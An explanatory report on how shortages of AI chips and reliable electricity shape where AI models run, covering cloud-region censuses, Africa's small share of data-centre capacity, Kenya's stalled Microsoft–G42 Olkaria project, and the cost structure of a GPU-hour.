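# How shortages of computing power and electricity shape where and how AI is used

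## What running an AI model requires, and which countries have it

Running an artificial intelligence (AI) model takes computing chips, steady electricity and, in most cases, a network connection. The word *compute* covers both the chips and the work they do, and a few countries hold most of it. Elsewhere, different places lack different things. One city may have fast mobile internet but no AI chips within a thousand kilometres, while another has a data centre but a grid that fails every day. People in such places still use AI, but the shortages affect where the model runs, how large it can be and what the user pays. These in turn affect how fast AI use spreads and who can see what people do with it.

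### The path of one request

When a shopkeeper in a small town types a question into a chatbot on a phone, the phone does little of the computing. It needs a charged battery and a radio signal from a mobile mast, which also needs electricity. The question travels from the mast by radio link or fibre, and often by undersea cable, to a data centre, a building full of servers. Many chatbot companies rent these servers from a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft. Cloud companies group their data centres into *cloud regions*, each a cluster of linked sites in one area, usually named after a nearby city. A chatbot company that rents servers chooses the region, and therefore which country the shopkeeper's question goes to.

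At the data centre, software cuts the question into *tokens*, units of text that are often parts of words. A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, its *parameters*. The chips multiply the numbers that stand for the tokens by the parameters to produce the next token, add it to the text, and repeat until the reply is complete. Running a finished model to answer requests is called *inference*. The multiplications are simple but enormously numerous, and a *GPU* (graphics processing unit) does thousands at once where an ordinary processor does a few. Memory matters as much as speed. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters fills 140 gigabytes, more than ten times the memory of most phones, which is why the phone had to send the request to a data centre.

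The chips draw electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat. A short question uses very little. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, calculates in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) that if simple AI text queries replaced all conventional web searches, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1 percent of what data centres consume now. Generating video, reasoning at length or carrying out a long task autonomously can take hundreds or thousands of times as much electricity per request.

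AI servers are hard to supply with electricity because they draw a lot of power in a small space and their demand changes quickly. By 2027 a single rack of them, about the size of a large refrigerator, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The load of an AI data centre can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second, and each rack gives off as much heat as 30 gas boilers. Data centres therefore need batteries to cover power cuts and swings in load, and cooling that runs continuously.

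The electricity needed for cooling and other overheads differs by place. The usual measure is *power usage effectiveness*, the electricity a whole site uses divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. A site with no overheads would score 1. The IEA puts the 2025 average at 1.30 in the United States, 1.77 in Africa and 1.88 in the Middle East. The same computing therefore takes about 36 percent more electricity at an average African site than at an average American one. Climate and size each account for part of that gap, since the giant data centres of the big cloud companies average 1.13 worldwide and the server rooms that firms run for themselves average 1.89.

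### Training and inference

Before the shopkeeper could use the model, someone had to train it. In *training*, chips process a vast body of text and adjust the model's parameters a little at a time until it predicts the text well. Developers measure the size of a training run in *FLOPs*, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A large run occupies thousands of the newest chips for weeks. The chips must sit close together because they constantly exchange results, but they can be far from users because nobody is waiting for an answer during training.

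Inference, or running a trained model, splits into millions of small separate jobs, so it can use fewer and older chips than training, but users are waiting for the result. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) interviewed ten experts from cloud companies, research and policy for *Compute North vs. Compute South*. Informants said developers could usually send training jobs to American cloud regions without losing much performance. Voice assistants and similar services, however, work less well when the server is far away, and the cost of moving data can add up. People may therefore hardly notice if their country has no training capacity. A lack of inference capacity affects them sooner, through delays or costs, and leaves them dependent on machines in another country.

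### The Oxford census of cloud regions

The same three researchers, two of them at the Oxford Internet Institute, made the first systematic map of where this capacity is. In October 2023 they searched the websites and customer interfaces of six cloud companies: Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China. They listed every cloud region and noted which of five Nvidia GPUs a customer could rent there. They found three of the five: the V100 of 2017, the A100 of 2020 and the H100 of 2023, then the strongest chip for training common AI models. They did not find the other two, which Nvidia had designed to stay within American limits on exports to China, in any region.

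The count came to 187 cloud regions in 39 countries, but only 30 of those countries had a region with GPUs. Of the world's 101 regions with GPUs, China had 27 and the United States had 22, together almost half. The American regions had much better chips. Eight of the nine regions that offered the H100 were in the United States, and the ninth was in the Netherlands.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues then sorted countries by the best chip customers could rent there. The "Compute North" was the 17 countries that offered an A100 or H100, chips fit for training. Apart from China and India, nearly all of them were rich. In another 13 countries, the "Compute South", the best chip available was the V100, which the researchers judged too slow for training but adequate for inference. This group included Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but also Switzerland. Every other country was in the "Compute Desert",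 where none of the six companies had a region with GPUs. The Desert included all low-income countries, but in the 2023 data it also included Norway, Belgium and the United Arab Emirates.

The middle category looks more generous now than it did then, because a V100 has at most 32 gigabytes of memory. The 140-gigabyte model from the example above would need five of them just to load, so "fit for inference" means fit to run some models, but not the largest.

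The researchers published an update in June 2025 that covered nine companies, three of them European. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they found 225 cloud regions, of which 132, spread across 33 countries, had AI chips. In 24 of these countries the chips were good enough for training, and in the other nine only for inference. The training group was up from 17 countries, which partly fits the idea that the newest chips simply take time to spread. But some of that growth must come from the longer list of companies, and most of it seems to come from better chips in countries that already had a cloud region. The number of countries with any AI chips rose by only three.

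Argentina, Chile and Peru each had one cloud region with V100s in 2023, but by 2025 Brazil was the only host left in South America. The three countries had so little capacity that one provider retiring an old chip, or the researchers no longer counting it, could produce such a change. South Africa was the only host in Africa. That was still true in January 2026, when six companies (a different six, including Oracle and IBM) ran 238 regions in total, according to S&P Global's *Hyperscalers continue global data center expansion despite geopolitical tensions* (2026). Oracle plans regions in Kenya and Morocco.

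### What a census of public clouds misses

The largest gap in the map is the number of chips in each region. A region with a few dozen H100s counts the same as one with fifty thousand, because cloud companies keep the numbers secret. None of the ten interviewees would or could give a figure. They broadly agreed that American regions probably hold more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere, so true quantities would make the map more lopsided. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has since automated the count by querying the cloud companies' own interfaces zone by zone, but its data also record only which chips a customer can rent in a place, not how many there are.

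The 2023 census also left out Google's own AI chips, which probably make up a sizeable part of the world total, and everything that is not for rent to the public, including government supercomputers and the private clusters of companies such as Meta. Finland, for example, falls in the Compute Desert on the 2023 data, yet the town of Kajaani has LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 GPUs. The census also omits smaller local cloud companies, which may be the only providers in a country with no Amazon or Alibaba region.

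Regions with AI chips are also often run by companies from other countries. American companies run 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, but only 26 are in the United States, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. At least 61 of the American-run regions are therefore abroad, where some American laws still bind the companies.

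### Shares of the world's capacity

Measuring data centre capacity in watts partly accounts for differences in size, since a large site draws more power than a small one. The IEA estimates that data centres of every kind, including those that only store files or host websites, had 114 gigawatts of installed capacity worldwide in 2025. The United States had 52 gigawatts (46 percent), China 28 (25 percent) and Europe 17.

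For AI alone the American share is much higher. In *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) compiled an inventory of 9,946 data centres from public records and used power capacity, cooling and similar signs to identify those built for AI. They put 9.2 of 13.8 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity in the United States in 2024, or 67 percent, and published plans would raise that share to 73 percent in 2030. The inventory includes only what operators or officials disclose, so it probably undercounts countries where they disclose little. In *Geopolitics of AI*, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, reached a similar result by a quite different method. They followed chips through customs records, added China's own production, and estimated that 72 percent of all AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the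 United States and about 10 percent in China.

The figure for China is less certain than the others. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers have brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and the middle value would be about a third of all the compute China has. Even so, China has a quarter of the world's data-centre capacity but roughly a tenth of its AI compute. This suggests that it has the buildings and the power but lacks the chips, which American export controls keep scarce. American developers can buy the chips but wait years for a connection to the grid, and some are building gas plants on site instead.

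In June 2025, high-income countries had 77 percent of the world's colocation capacity (data centres whose owners rent out space to many customers), according to the World Bank. Upper-middle-income countries had 18 percent, lower-middle-income countries 5 percent and low-income countries less than 0.1 percent. These figures exclude the centres that the largest cloud companies build for themselves.

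Published figures for Africa's share of world capacity range from about 0.35 percent to 1 percent. The Guardian Nigeria's *Africa's digital capacity lags as 1.4b people shares 1% compute power* attributes the highest figure to an official of the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's arm for private investment. The South African news site ITWeb reports a middle figure of 0.6 percent from the Africa Data Centres Association, a trade body. According to Radio Algérie's *Africa on Track to Triple Its Data Center Capacity by 2030* (2026), the association counts only IT load, the power that goes to computing equipment.

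| Estimate | What it measures | Africa | Share of world | World total behind the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | Computing equipment plus cooling and power equipment, 2025 | 0.4 GW | about 0.35% | 114 GW |
| Africa Data Centres Association | IT load in operation, early 2026 | 0.36 GW | 0.6% | about 60 GW (implied) |
| IFC official | Total installed capacity | about 0.5 GW | 1% | about 50 GW (implied) |

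Estimates of Africa's capacity are fairly close, so most of the variation in its share comes from the world total, which sources count differently. With The Guardian Nigeria's world figure of 122 gigawatts, the IFC's 1 percent would become 0.4 percent. The African estimates still differ, however. The IEA, counting only IT load, puts the continent at about 0.2 gigawatts, a little over half the association's figure. It gets this number by dividing up worldwide server shipments using market data, a method that could easily miss small operators. The evidence supports a share under 1 percent but not a more exact figure. Forecasts don't show the share rising. If every African project now under construction or planned went ahead, the continent would have about 1.2 gigawatts, but the association expects its share would still be about 0.6 percent because other regions are building too.

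### Access to electricity and reliable supply

Access to electricity means that a household has a connection, while reliability is how many hours a day the power flows. According to *Three Numbers That Define AI's Energy Decade* by SEforALL, an international organisation that promotes access to energy, 666 million people have no electricity, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Comparable figures for reliability are much harder to find. A connection does not guarantee a reliable supply. Nigeria's grid often delivers power for only a few hours a day, Pulse Kenya's *Africa's data center market is booming but exposing deep cracks* (2025) reported, and the country's data centres, which need an estimated 137 megawatts, rely heavily on diesel generators.

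Reliability can be measured as *availability*, the share of hours in which a system has power and works. A home with four hours of supply a day counts as having access, but its availability is only 17 percent. That is enough for a phone, which can charge in those four hours and run on its battery for the rest of the day, but a server would need a second source of power. Access therefore largely determines who can use AI at all, while reliability largely determines where servers can be located.

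Obinna Isiadinso, who leads the IFC's investments in data centres, argues in The Guardian Nigeria that Africa has moved from a "connectivity gap" to a "compute gap". This may well be right for a bank in Lagos or Nairobi, but the connectivity gap has not closed for a farmer outside mobile coverage or for anyone who buys data by the megabyte.

### Options for a user without local capacity

A user in the Compute Desert, or with only a few hours of power a day, has three ways to get an answer from a model. The most common is probably the shopkeeper's, which is to send the request to a *hosted model*, one that runs on its provider's servers. Those servers may well be abroad. People use hosted models through an app, and companies' software connects through an *API*, a programming interface. The user needs a charged device, a working network and money for data or fees, but no local chips. Developers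 can also rent foreign chips directly. The Kenyan startups Qhala and Amini do this at night, when, according to The Decoder, overseas capacity costs less.

A school, clinic or firm can instead run a small model on its own hardware, such as an office computer or a cheap server with a single GPU. The model must be *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters, and it must fit in the machine's memory. The machine needs power whenever people want to use the model, but it can work with a slow internet connection or none.

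The third way is an *offline system*, which runs the model on a phone or another local device without a network connection. The device's battery, memory and processor limit what the model can do.

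## How weak power grids limit data centres

A company building a data centre needs four things from the electricity system: enough generation, lines that carry the power to the site, a connection date from the network operator that it can plan around, and an almost uninterrupted supply. Many countries can offer only some of these. A company that cannot get all four waits, pays for a private power plant or builds elsewhere.

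### What a data centre needs from a grid

Generating capacity is the rate at which power stations can supply electricity, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, or 1,000 MW). A country's installed capacity overstates what it can deliver at any given moment, because solar panels stop producing at sunset and dams run low in dry years. The useful figure for a new customer is the spare capacity at the hour of highest demand, which in Kenya falls in the evening. A factory can sometimes move its heavy work to the night, but a data centre that serves cloud customers runs around the clock, so it adds to peak demand.

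The electricity then has to reach the data centre. In *From blooms to bytes*, the activist Julius Okoth (2026) describes how three companies share the work in Kenya: KenGen generates electricity, KETRACO runs the high-voltage lines, and Kenya Power sells to homes and firms. If the lines are too weak, a power station can have spare output while a city has blackouts. Building a data centre beside the power station avoids this problem.

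Transmission lines also take much longer to build than data centres. According to Global Issues' *AI datacentres pose growing threat to electricity systems worldwide* (2026), the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) warned of this gap in September 2026, estimating that developers can often build and connect a large data centre in two to five years, while expanding transmission lines can take more than ten. Planning and approval take up much of the time for transmission lines, so money alone does not shorten it by much.

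A data centre's strictest requirement is continuous power. A cloud company that promises 99.9 percent availability can be down for less than nine hours a year. AI sites can also destabilise the grid, because their load can suddenly change by half or more and grid operators must keep supply and demand equal from second to second. UNECE warns of voltage oscillations, accidental disconnections and failures that spread across the network. The danger depends on the size of the site relative to the grid. Kenya's record peak demand is 2,444 MW. A 100 MW site there could swing by 50 MW, about 2 percent of that peak, which operators could probably manage. A 1 GW site could swing by 500 MW, about a fifth of the peak, and would need very large batteries to prevent blackouts elsewhere in the country.

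### Batteries, generators and the price of power

When the grid fails, batteries take over at once and carry the servers for some minutes, which gives diesel generators time to start. The generators can then run for as long as someone keeps delivering fuel. Where the grid fails for an hour a year, this equipment is a kind of insurance. Where it fails every day, the generators become a second power station with expensive fuel, and the operator pays a mixture of two prices:

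blended price = (1 − o) × grid price + o × generator price

Here o is the share of hours without grid power. Kimani (2026), in *Kenya's $1B Microsoft data centre project in limbo over power concerns*, reports that President William Ruto disclosed daily load-shedding, meaning deliberate cuts to parts of the grid, between 5 pm and 10 pm. Five hours in 24 gives a rough value for o of 0.21 in Kenya. If grid power costs 15 US cents per kilowatt-hour and diesel power costs 45 cents, the blended price is 0.79 × 15 + 0.21 × 45, or about 21 cents, 42 percent above the grid price. These prices are illustrative, not Kenyan tariffs, though diesel power commonly costs several times as much as grid power.

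At the same two prices, one hour a day without the grid would raise the average price of electricity by only 8 percent. Twenty hours a day would raise it to 40 cents a kilowatt-hour, and the site would run mostly on diesel.

The Kenyan result is probably too high for any single site, since utilities usually rotate load-shedding between areas and a site connected directly to a power station might escape it. But the formula leaves out the price of the generators and batteries, and any outage that the backup fails to cover also leaves expensive chips idle. The IEA calculates that a data centre running on its own gas plant must build 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than it needs, to cover breakdowns and swings in load. Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*, put the emissions of diesel generators per kilowatt-hour at two to three times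 those of even the dirtiest national grids, and note that operators rarely report them.

Many Kenyan firms already generate some of their own power. By December 2023 they had 449.5 MW of private capacity, about 12 percent of the national total, according to the business news site Khusoko. Khusoko attributes this to an unreliable grid, but that is probably only part of the reason. Much of the new capacity is solar, which can't supply power during an evening blackout without batteries, so some firms may just want cheaper daytime power.

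### The Microsoft and G42 project in Kenya

In May 2024, during Kenyan President William Ruto's state visit to Washington, Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi technology company G42 announced a $1 billion package of digital investment in Kenya. The main project was a data centre at Olkaria, a geothermal field about 100 kilometres from Nairobi where the power company KenGen generates electricity from underground steam. The site would run entirely on geothermal power and host a new region for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. G42 said the region would open within 24 months of the signing of definitive agreements, but the parties planned to sign only a letter of intent that week.

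Olkaria seemed to meet all four requirements. Geothermal plants run day and night in any weather, the data centre would stand next to them, and the government had set aside the land. But Semafor's *Africa’s forgotten battleground in the US-China tech war* (2025) reported that the site was still untouched in September 2025, about eight months before the planned opening. Two people with direct knowledge of the project said the partners were still looking for a business rationale and a workable financial model.

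Ruto gave a different explanation to Kenyans in Doha in November 2025, and repeated it in Nairobi the following spring. He said that one data centre needed 1,000 MW, and that the government would have to cut off power to half the country to switch it on. Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) concluded that the project was unlikely to go ahead.

A few days later Bloomberg reported another cause. According to people familiar with the talks, Microsoft and G42 wanted the Kenyan government to promise to buy a set amount of capacity every year (Bloomberg Law, *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands*, 2026). The talks broke down when the government could not offer guarantees at the level Microsoft wanted. The capacity was computing, not electricity (Tolomia, *A $1 billion Microsoft data center is stalling*, 2026).

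Officials deny that the Olkaria project is dead. John Tanui, the principal secretary at the information ministry, told Bloomberg that talks were continuing and that the scale "still requires some structuring". By August 2026, Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) described the project as suspended. In September, Microsoft appointed Angela Nganga, who has a background in government relations, to lead East Africa. *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) called Olkaria the company's most stalled African project.

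### How far each explanation holds

Ruto's figure is for the finished project, not its first phase. G42's May 2024 announcement gives no megawatt figure, but two months earlier G42 had announced a geothermal campus with the Kenyan developer EcoCloud that would start at 100 MW and could grow to 1 GW, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. Sandy Okoth, a director at the state agency Invest Kenya (not the activist quoted above), also told allAfrica that a 100 MW pilot would come first, followed by 1 GW. The two stages would have placed very different loads on the grid. The comparison below uses KenGen data from Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's massive Kenya AI data center*.

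| Measure of Kenya's supply | First phase, 100 MW | Full project, 1,000 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Record peak demand, 2,444 MW | 4% | 41% |
| Installed capacity, about 3,000 MW | 3% | 33% |
| Current output of Olkaria, about 950 MW | 11% | 105% |

Kimani puts peak demand higher, at more than 3,000 MW, but the KenGen figure is closer to the 2,300 MW that Ruto cited in Doha and the 2,400 MW that Sandy Okoth cited. "Half the country" therefore exaggerates the full project's share of peak demand. It may be about right for the project's share of total electricity use, because a data centre keeps running at night, when other demand falls.

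The grid could not have carried the full gigawatt, and KenGen would have had to more than double Olkaria's output to supply it. The first phase needed only 100 MW, which would have had a modest effect on the grid. But Kenya already cuts power to some customers in the evening, and another 100 MW of demand at 7 pm would have deepened those cuts unless KenGen added generating capacity or the site used less power at that hour.

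The $1 billion budget also suggests that nobody was about to build a gigawatt. Microsoft plans to spend $190 billion on capital investment in 2026 and adds about 1 GW of data centres every three months, according to Tom's Hardware. That is very roughly $47 billion per gigawatt, including chips, so the whole package would buy about 20 MW. A building without AI chips costs much less, so $1 billion might have paid for a good part of the first phase, but hardly for a site ten times the size of that phase.

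Ruto also had a reason to stress electricity. According to Semafor, he used the project to argue for a $38 billion programme of energy and other infrastructure, and he faces an election in 2027.

The payment explanation rests partly on anonymous sources, but other accounts are consistent with it. Sandy Okoth said on the record that the main obstacle was risk, because G42 wanted state guarantees for the full expansion, which would have left taxpayers liable for a private investment. As a government official, he had an interest in making the refusal look prudent. Unnamed officials told Semafor that the National Treasury had already declined to approve funding in 2025. Kenya had a tight budget and was in dispute with the International Monetary Fund over loan conditions, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands*.

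Microsoft wanted a guarantee because it could not see enough other customers. East Africa's data centres had a combined load of about 30 MW in 2025, according to an industry estimate cited by allAfrica, and the project's first phase alone would have had capacity for more than three times that. This is the best evidence that the project stalled for lack of buyers. Power shortages would have stopped it later, after the first phase but before it reached a gigawatt.

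### Where the investment went

No one has moved the Olkaria project itself to another country, but in April 2026 Microsoft announced that it would spend $329 million expanding its existing cloud regions in South Africa. The Next Web interprets this partly as a hedge against the Kenyan delays. South Africa has more private customers, so there is little need for a state guarantee there. Much larger sums went to rich countries. In September 2025, the month Semafor described the empty site at Olkaria, Microsoft announced a $4 billion data centre in Wisconsin.

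A smaller project in Kenya has gone ahead. Nxtra, a subsidiary of the mobile operator Airtel Africa, began building a 44 MW data centre at Tatu City, near Nairobi, in September 2025. EcoCloud is still discussing a 60 MW project with the government. Each would need power equal to about 2 percent of Kenya's peak demand.

The Greek company Amaco has proposed a data centre in Mombasa that would run entirely on its own power, according to Whitehead (2026) in *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa*. Beja, in *Mombasa industrial park set for Sh90 billion power plant, AI project*, reports a figure of about $700 million for an energy and AI project there by Amaco and the industrial-park company Arise. It is unclear whether this is the first stage of the $1.5bn project or a smaller plan. Either way, going off-grid would remove Ruto's objection but not Microsoft's, since Amaco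 will also have to find customers.

### Rwanda and Bangladesh

On a smaller grid, even the first phase would have been too large. Rwanda has about 406 MW of generating capacity, so a 100 MW AI data centre would take a quarter of it. (allAfrica's "nearly a third" overstates the share.) If such a site's load swung by half, demand on the grid would change by 50 MW in a second, or about 12 percent of the country's capacity. Stanislav Kazanov, a data engineer who spoke to allAfrica, recommends small modular data centres beside geothermal or solar plants, which also avoids a ten-year wait for better power lines. According to Syed and colleagues, a cluster of 1,024 H100 GPUs in a hot climate with ordinary cooling needs about 2.35 MW. That is 0.6 percent of Rwanda's capacity. Such a cluster is far too small to train a leading model, but it could answer a great many requests.

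In Bangladesh, by contrast, nearly everyone has a grid connection, but the supply is unreliable and power rationing is common. According to Syed and colleagues, the national AI policy calls for central purchasing of GPUs for government agencies but does not specify how the grid will absorb them, or where to build the data centres in a country where more than a fifth of the land floods in an average year. On the Bangladeshi grid, which burns mostly fossil fuel, the 1,024-GPU cluster would emit about 14,300 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, compared with about 2,000 in Kenya and 400 in Sweden, not counting any diesel. These figures are modelled from national averages and are useful only for comparing countries. A 2 MW load is tiny for a country of Bangladesh's size, so the difficulty is keeping the supply steady more than generating enough power.

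### Shortages in rich countries

Rich countries run short of power for data centres too, mostly because demand is growing faster than anyone can build power lines. The IEA projects that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about 3 percent of world demand, up from 485 in 2025, and that use by AI-focused data centres will triple. The total increase equals about 53 GW of continuous power, some 17 times Kenya's installed capacity. The IEA thinks growth much faster than this is now less likely before 2030 because grid connections, gas turbines and advanced chips are scarce, though it sees room for higher demand after 2030.

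Developers in Britain have proposed 140 data centres that could together need 50 GW, according to the IET, a professional body for engineers. That is 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand. Developers will surely not build them all, but they are competing for the same power lines, and network planners cannot easily tell in advance which proposals are serious. Ireland has restricted new connections in Dublin, and the Netherlands limits where companies may build. Tom's Hardware reports that shortages of electrical equipment have delayed or cancelled nearly half of the data centres planned for 2026 in the United States.

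American developers can build gas plants on site, which few African developers can afford to do. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of these plants to supply data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Even the low figure is about five times Kenya's installed capacity. But the plants may not be much quicker than a grid connection, since turbines are also scarce, and satellite images show land clearing or construction at only about a fifth of the American projects. Most developers still prefer a grid connection when they can get one.

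### A forecast of where data centres will go

In *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) forecast where six American companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle and Apple) will build data centres up to 2030. They expect more than 90 percent of the companies' AI computing capacity to be in North America, Western Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. They measured the strain on a place's power system by dividing the electricity its data centres will need by what its power stations can generate. They treated a ratio above 0.25 as a sign that the place may need new transmission lines or extra supply at peak hours. The ratio was near 0.5 in Ireland and above 0.25 in Oregon, but below 0.10 in Texas, Japan and Australia.

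Using capacity instead of annual energy gives a cruder ratio of 0.03 for the first phase at Olkaria and 0.33 for the full gigawatt. For a 100 MW site in Rwanda, it would be 0.25. Ireland may therefore end up under more strain than Kenya would have been with the whole project. But Ireland's strain has built up over many years, with paying customers, in a power system that can afford to expand.

The forecast warrants caution. The researchers had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, read company reports, policy papers and news, and raised the odds for places that the documents mentioned in a positive tone. Places that companies seldom write about will therefore score low almost automatically. The published formula also multiplies relevance by a tone score that can fall below zero, so taken literally it can produce a negative probability. Other evidence supports the broad pattern, as Syed and colleagues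 cite an IEA finding that Africa, the Middle East and Latin America together receive less than 4 percent of new data-centre capacity. The stress ratios for single states and countries deserve much less confidence.

### Households, prices and water

People disagree about whether data centres in countries short of power take electricity from households or help pay for more of it. The activist Okoth opposes the Olkaria project, arguing that Kenya Power charges large industrial customers enough to keep prices low for rural and poor households. A data centre that buys directly from KenGen does not contribute to this subsidy, so Kenya Power may have to raise household tariffs to cover its fixed costs.

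He offers no measurements, and his argument depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the data centre would never have come on Kenya Power's terms, the company loses no existing revenue. Households lose if existing factories also switch to direct supply, which Kenya's new open-access rules make easier, or if KenGen sells the data centre evening power that would otherwise have gone to the grid. The second risk seems more immediate because Kenya sheds load at 5 pm.

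Syed and colleagues argue more generally that every megawatt for a data centre is one that homes, hospitals and farms cannot use. That is true for people who already have a connection and suffer power cuts. It is less true for people without electricity, because many have no line to their village and could not receive spare output from a distant power station. Data centres compete with them more directly for public money. *Africa's data center growth needs power sector overhaul* (Akwagyiram, 2026) reports a warning from Kyle Volpi Hiebert of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute, that digital infrastructure could divert funds from more urgent needs. The guarantee that Kenya refused would have carried that risk.

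Data centres could also help expand the power supply, because a large, steady customer gives investors a reason to build power plants. Robert Skjødt, who runs the African data-centre company Raxio, wants governments to let private generators sell to private buyers over the public grid, which is still rare in Africa. South Africa adopted this policy after 2022. Private generation surged, and Akwagyiram credits the reforms with helping to end the country's load-shedding. This is evidence that private buyers can finance new supply, but the reforms were open to industrial and commercial buyers generally, so they provide little evidence about data centres in particular.

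According to the IEA, a new data centre's effect on electricity prices depends on how much spare generation a country has. Its steady demand can lower prices by spreading fixed costs over more sales, but if supply is tight, it forces new investment and can raise them. Data centres also often reserve more capacity than they use at first, so a utility may build for demand that arrives late. UNECE adds that countries have no consistent rule for dividing the cost of grid upgrades between developers, power companies and consumers.

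Kenya's electricity supply seems to be tight in the evening, with some to spare at other hours, which is presumably why its government has introduced cheaper off-peak tariffs for heavy users. A data centre that cut its load between 5 pm and 10 pm would use the spare power and leave the evening supply to households. The IEA recommends deals in which developers accept such interruptions in return for a faster connection. Training runs can pause for five hours, but Olkaria was planned as a cloud region, and a cloud region that hosts government services can't pause for that long.

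There is a similar conflict over water at Olkaria. The site is in a dry area near Lake Naivasha, where flower farms and small farmers already draw on the same basin. Many data centres cool their servers by evaporating water. Syed and colleagues estimate that the 1,024-GPU cluster would use 13.7 million litres a year in Kenya with this method. At the same rate, 100 MW of computing equipment would use about a billion litres a year. Immersion cooling, which submerges the servers in a liquid that does not conduct electricity, cut water use by about 98 percent in their model for the United Arab Emirates. G42 promised water-saving technology for Olkaria but did not say how much water the site would use.

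## Why cheap electricity is not enough to attract AI computing

Several poorer countries have cheap electricity from underground steam, as in Kenya, or from rivers or natural gas. Some of their governments hope to earn more from it by selling computing abroad. How well that can work depends on electricity's share of the cost of computing.

### The cost of one GPU-hour

Companies usually sell computing by the *GPU-hour*, the use of one GPU for one hour. *The Price of Reasoning* (2026), a study of machine translation, estimates its cost with a formula by Zhuang and colleagues that adds up depreciation (the purchase price spread over the chip's working life), power and maintenance. A comparison of countries also needs the building and the cost of borrowing, which that formula omits. Leaving aside maintenance and staff, which are smaller items, this gives:

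cost per GPU-hour = hardware + building + finance + electricity

The hourly hardware cost is the purchase price divided by the hours the machine lasts. The online guide *Unit Economics* calculates the hourly electricity cost by multiplying the kilowatts each GPU needs by the site's power usage effectiveness and the price per kilowatt-hour.

Suppose an H100, with its share of the server and network, costs $40,000, lasts five years and draws 1.3 kilowatts. The site has the American average power usage effectiveness of 1.30 and pays 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that computing equipment takes about 80 percent of a data centre's capital budget. At that share, the building and its electrical and cooling equipment cost $10,000 per GPU, and they might last 15 years. Large technology companies pay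 about 6 percent a year for capital.

| Part | Calculation | Dollars per GPU-hour | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $40,000 ÷ 43,800 hours | 0.91 | 68% |
| Building | $10,000 ÷ 131,400 hours | 0.08 | 6% |
| Finance | 6 percent a year on both | 0.21 | 16% |
| Electricity | 1.3 kW × 1.30 × $0.08 | 0.14 | 10% |
| Total | | 1.34 | 100% |

The inputs are illustrative, but hardware costs nearly seven times as much as electricity here, close to the ratio of about seven estimated by the investment firm New Street Research and cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100 in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Electricity is about 5 percent of that price.

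Even free electricity would cut the cost of a GPU-hour by only a tenth. A local operator who paid 16 percent for capital instead of 6 percent would spend 31 cents more per GPU-hour on hardware alone, more than twice the cost of the electricity.

### Lokshin's trade model

In *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank working paper, Lokshin (2026) built the first formal model of international trade in computing and fitted it to data for 85 countries. The model is *Ricardian*, meaning that countries trade because their production costs differ.

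Lokshin starts with the cost of producing computing in each country, which depends on hardware, construction, electricity prices and climate, since hot places need more cooling. He corrects for energy subsidies, which make a country look cheap while its taxpayers cover the difference. He also caps each country's output, because a country with a small grid can't supply the world, however low its prices.

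The model then adds the cost of delivering the service to each foreign buyer. It treats delay as an *iceberg cost*, as if part of the cargo melted on the way. If 5 percent melts, the seller has to produce about 1.05 units for each unit that arrives. Lokshin bases this cost on measured network delays between pairs of countries and applies it to inference but not to training.

Distrust enters as a *sovereignty premium*, an extra cost that depends on both the buyer's country and the seller's. A German hospital might worry that a foreign government could read its data or cut off the service, and so accept a foreign offer only if it were much cheaper. In simplified form:

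delivered cost = production cost × (1 + delay cost) × (1 + sovereignty premium)

Suppose a GPU-hour costs $1.20 to produce in Kyrgyzstan and $1.38 in Germany, 15 percent more. With no delay cost and a premium of 16 percent, the Kyrgyz offer comes to $1.39, so the German buyer chooses the domestic supplier.

Several developing countries are among the cheapest producers when Lokshin leaves out the premium, but nearly all their potential exports to rich countries disappear when he includes it. This happens because hardware makes up about 90 percent of unit cost and has a world price, so production costs differ by only 12 to 20 percent between countries. Higher financing costs can also cancel a country's cost advantage. Raising the cost of capital by 10 percentage points adds about $0.29 per GPU-hour, roughly four times the spread in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers. The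 table's figures give $0.31 for the same increase, so Lokshin's estimate is plausible.

Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer of AI computing among the 85 countries ranked, but it has only 5 MW of data-centre capacity and almost no foreign investment in it. Malaysia, India and Brazil, which received the most such investment among developing countries, are in the middle of the cost ranking. Lokshin concludes that the cheap countries are held back by a lack of credibility, by which he means enforceable data rules, stable regulation, reliable power contracts, access to finance and good relations with the buyers' governments.

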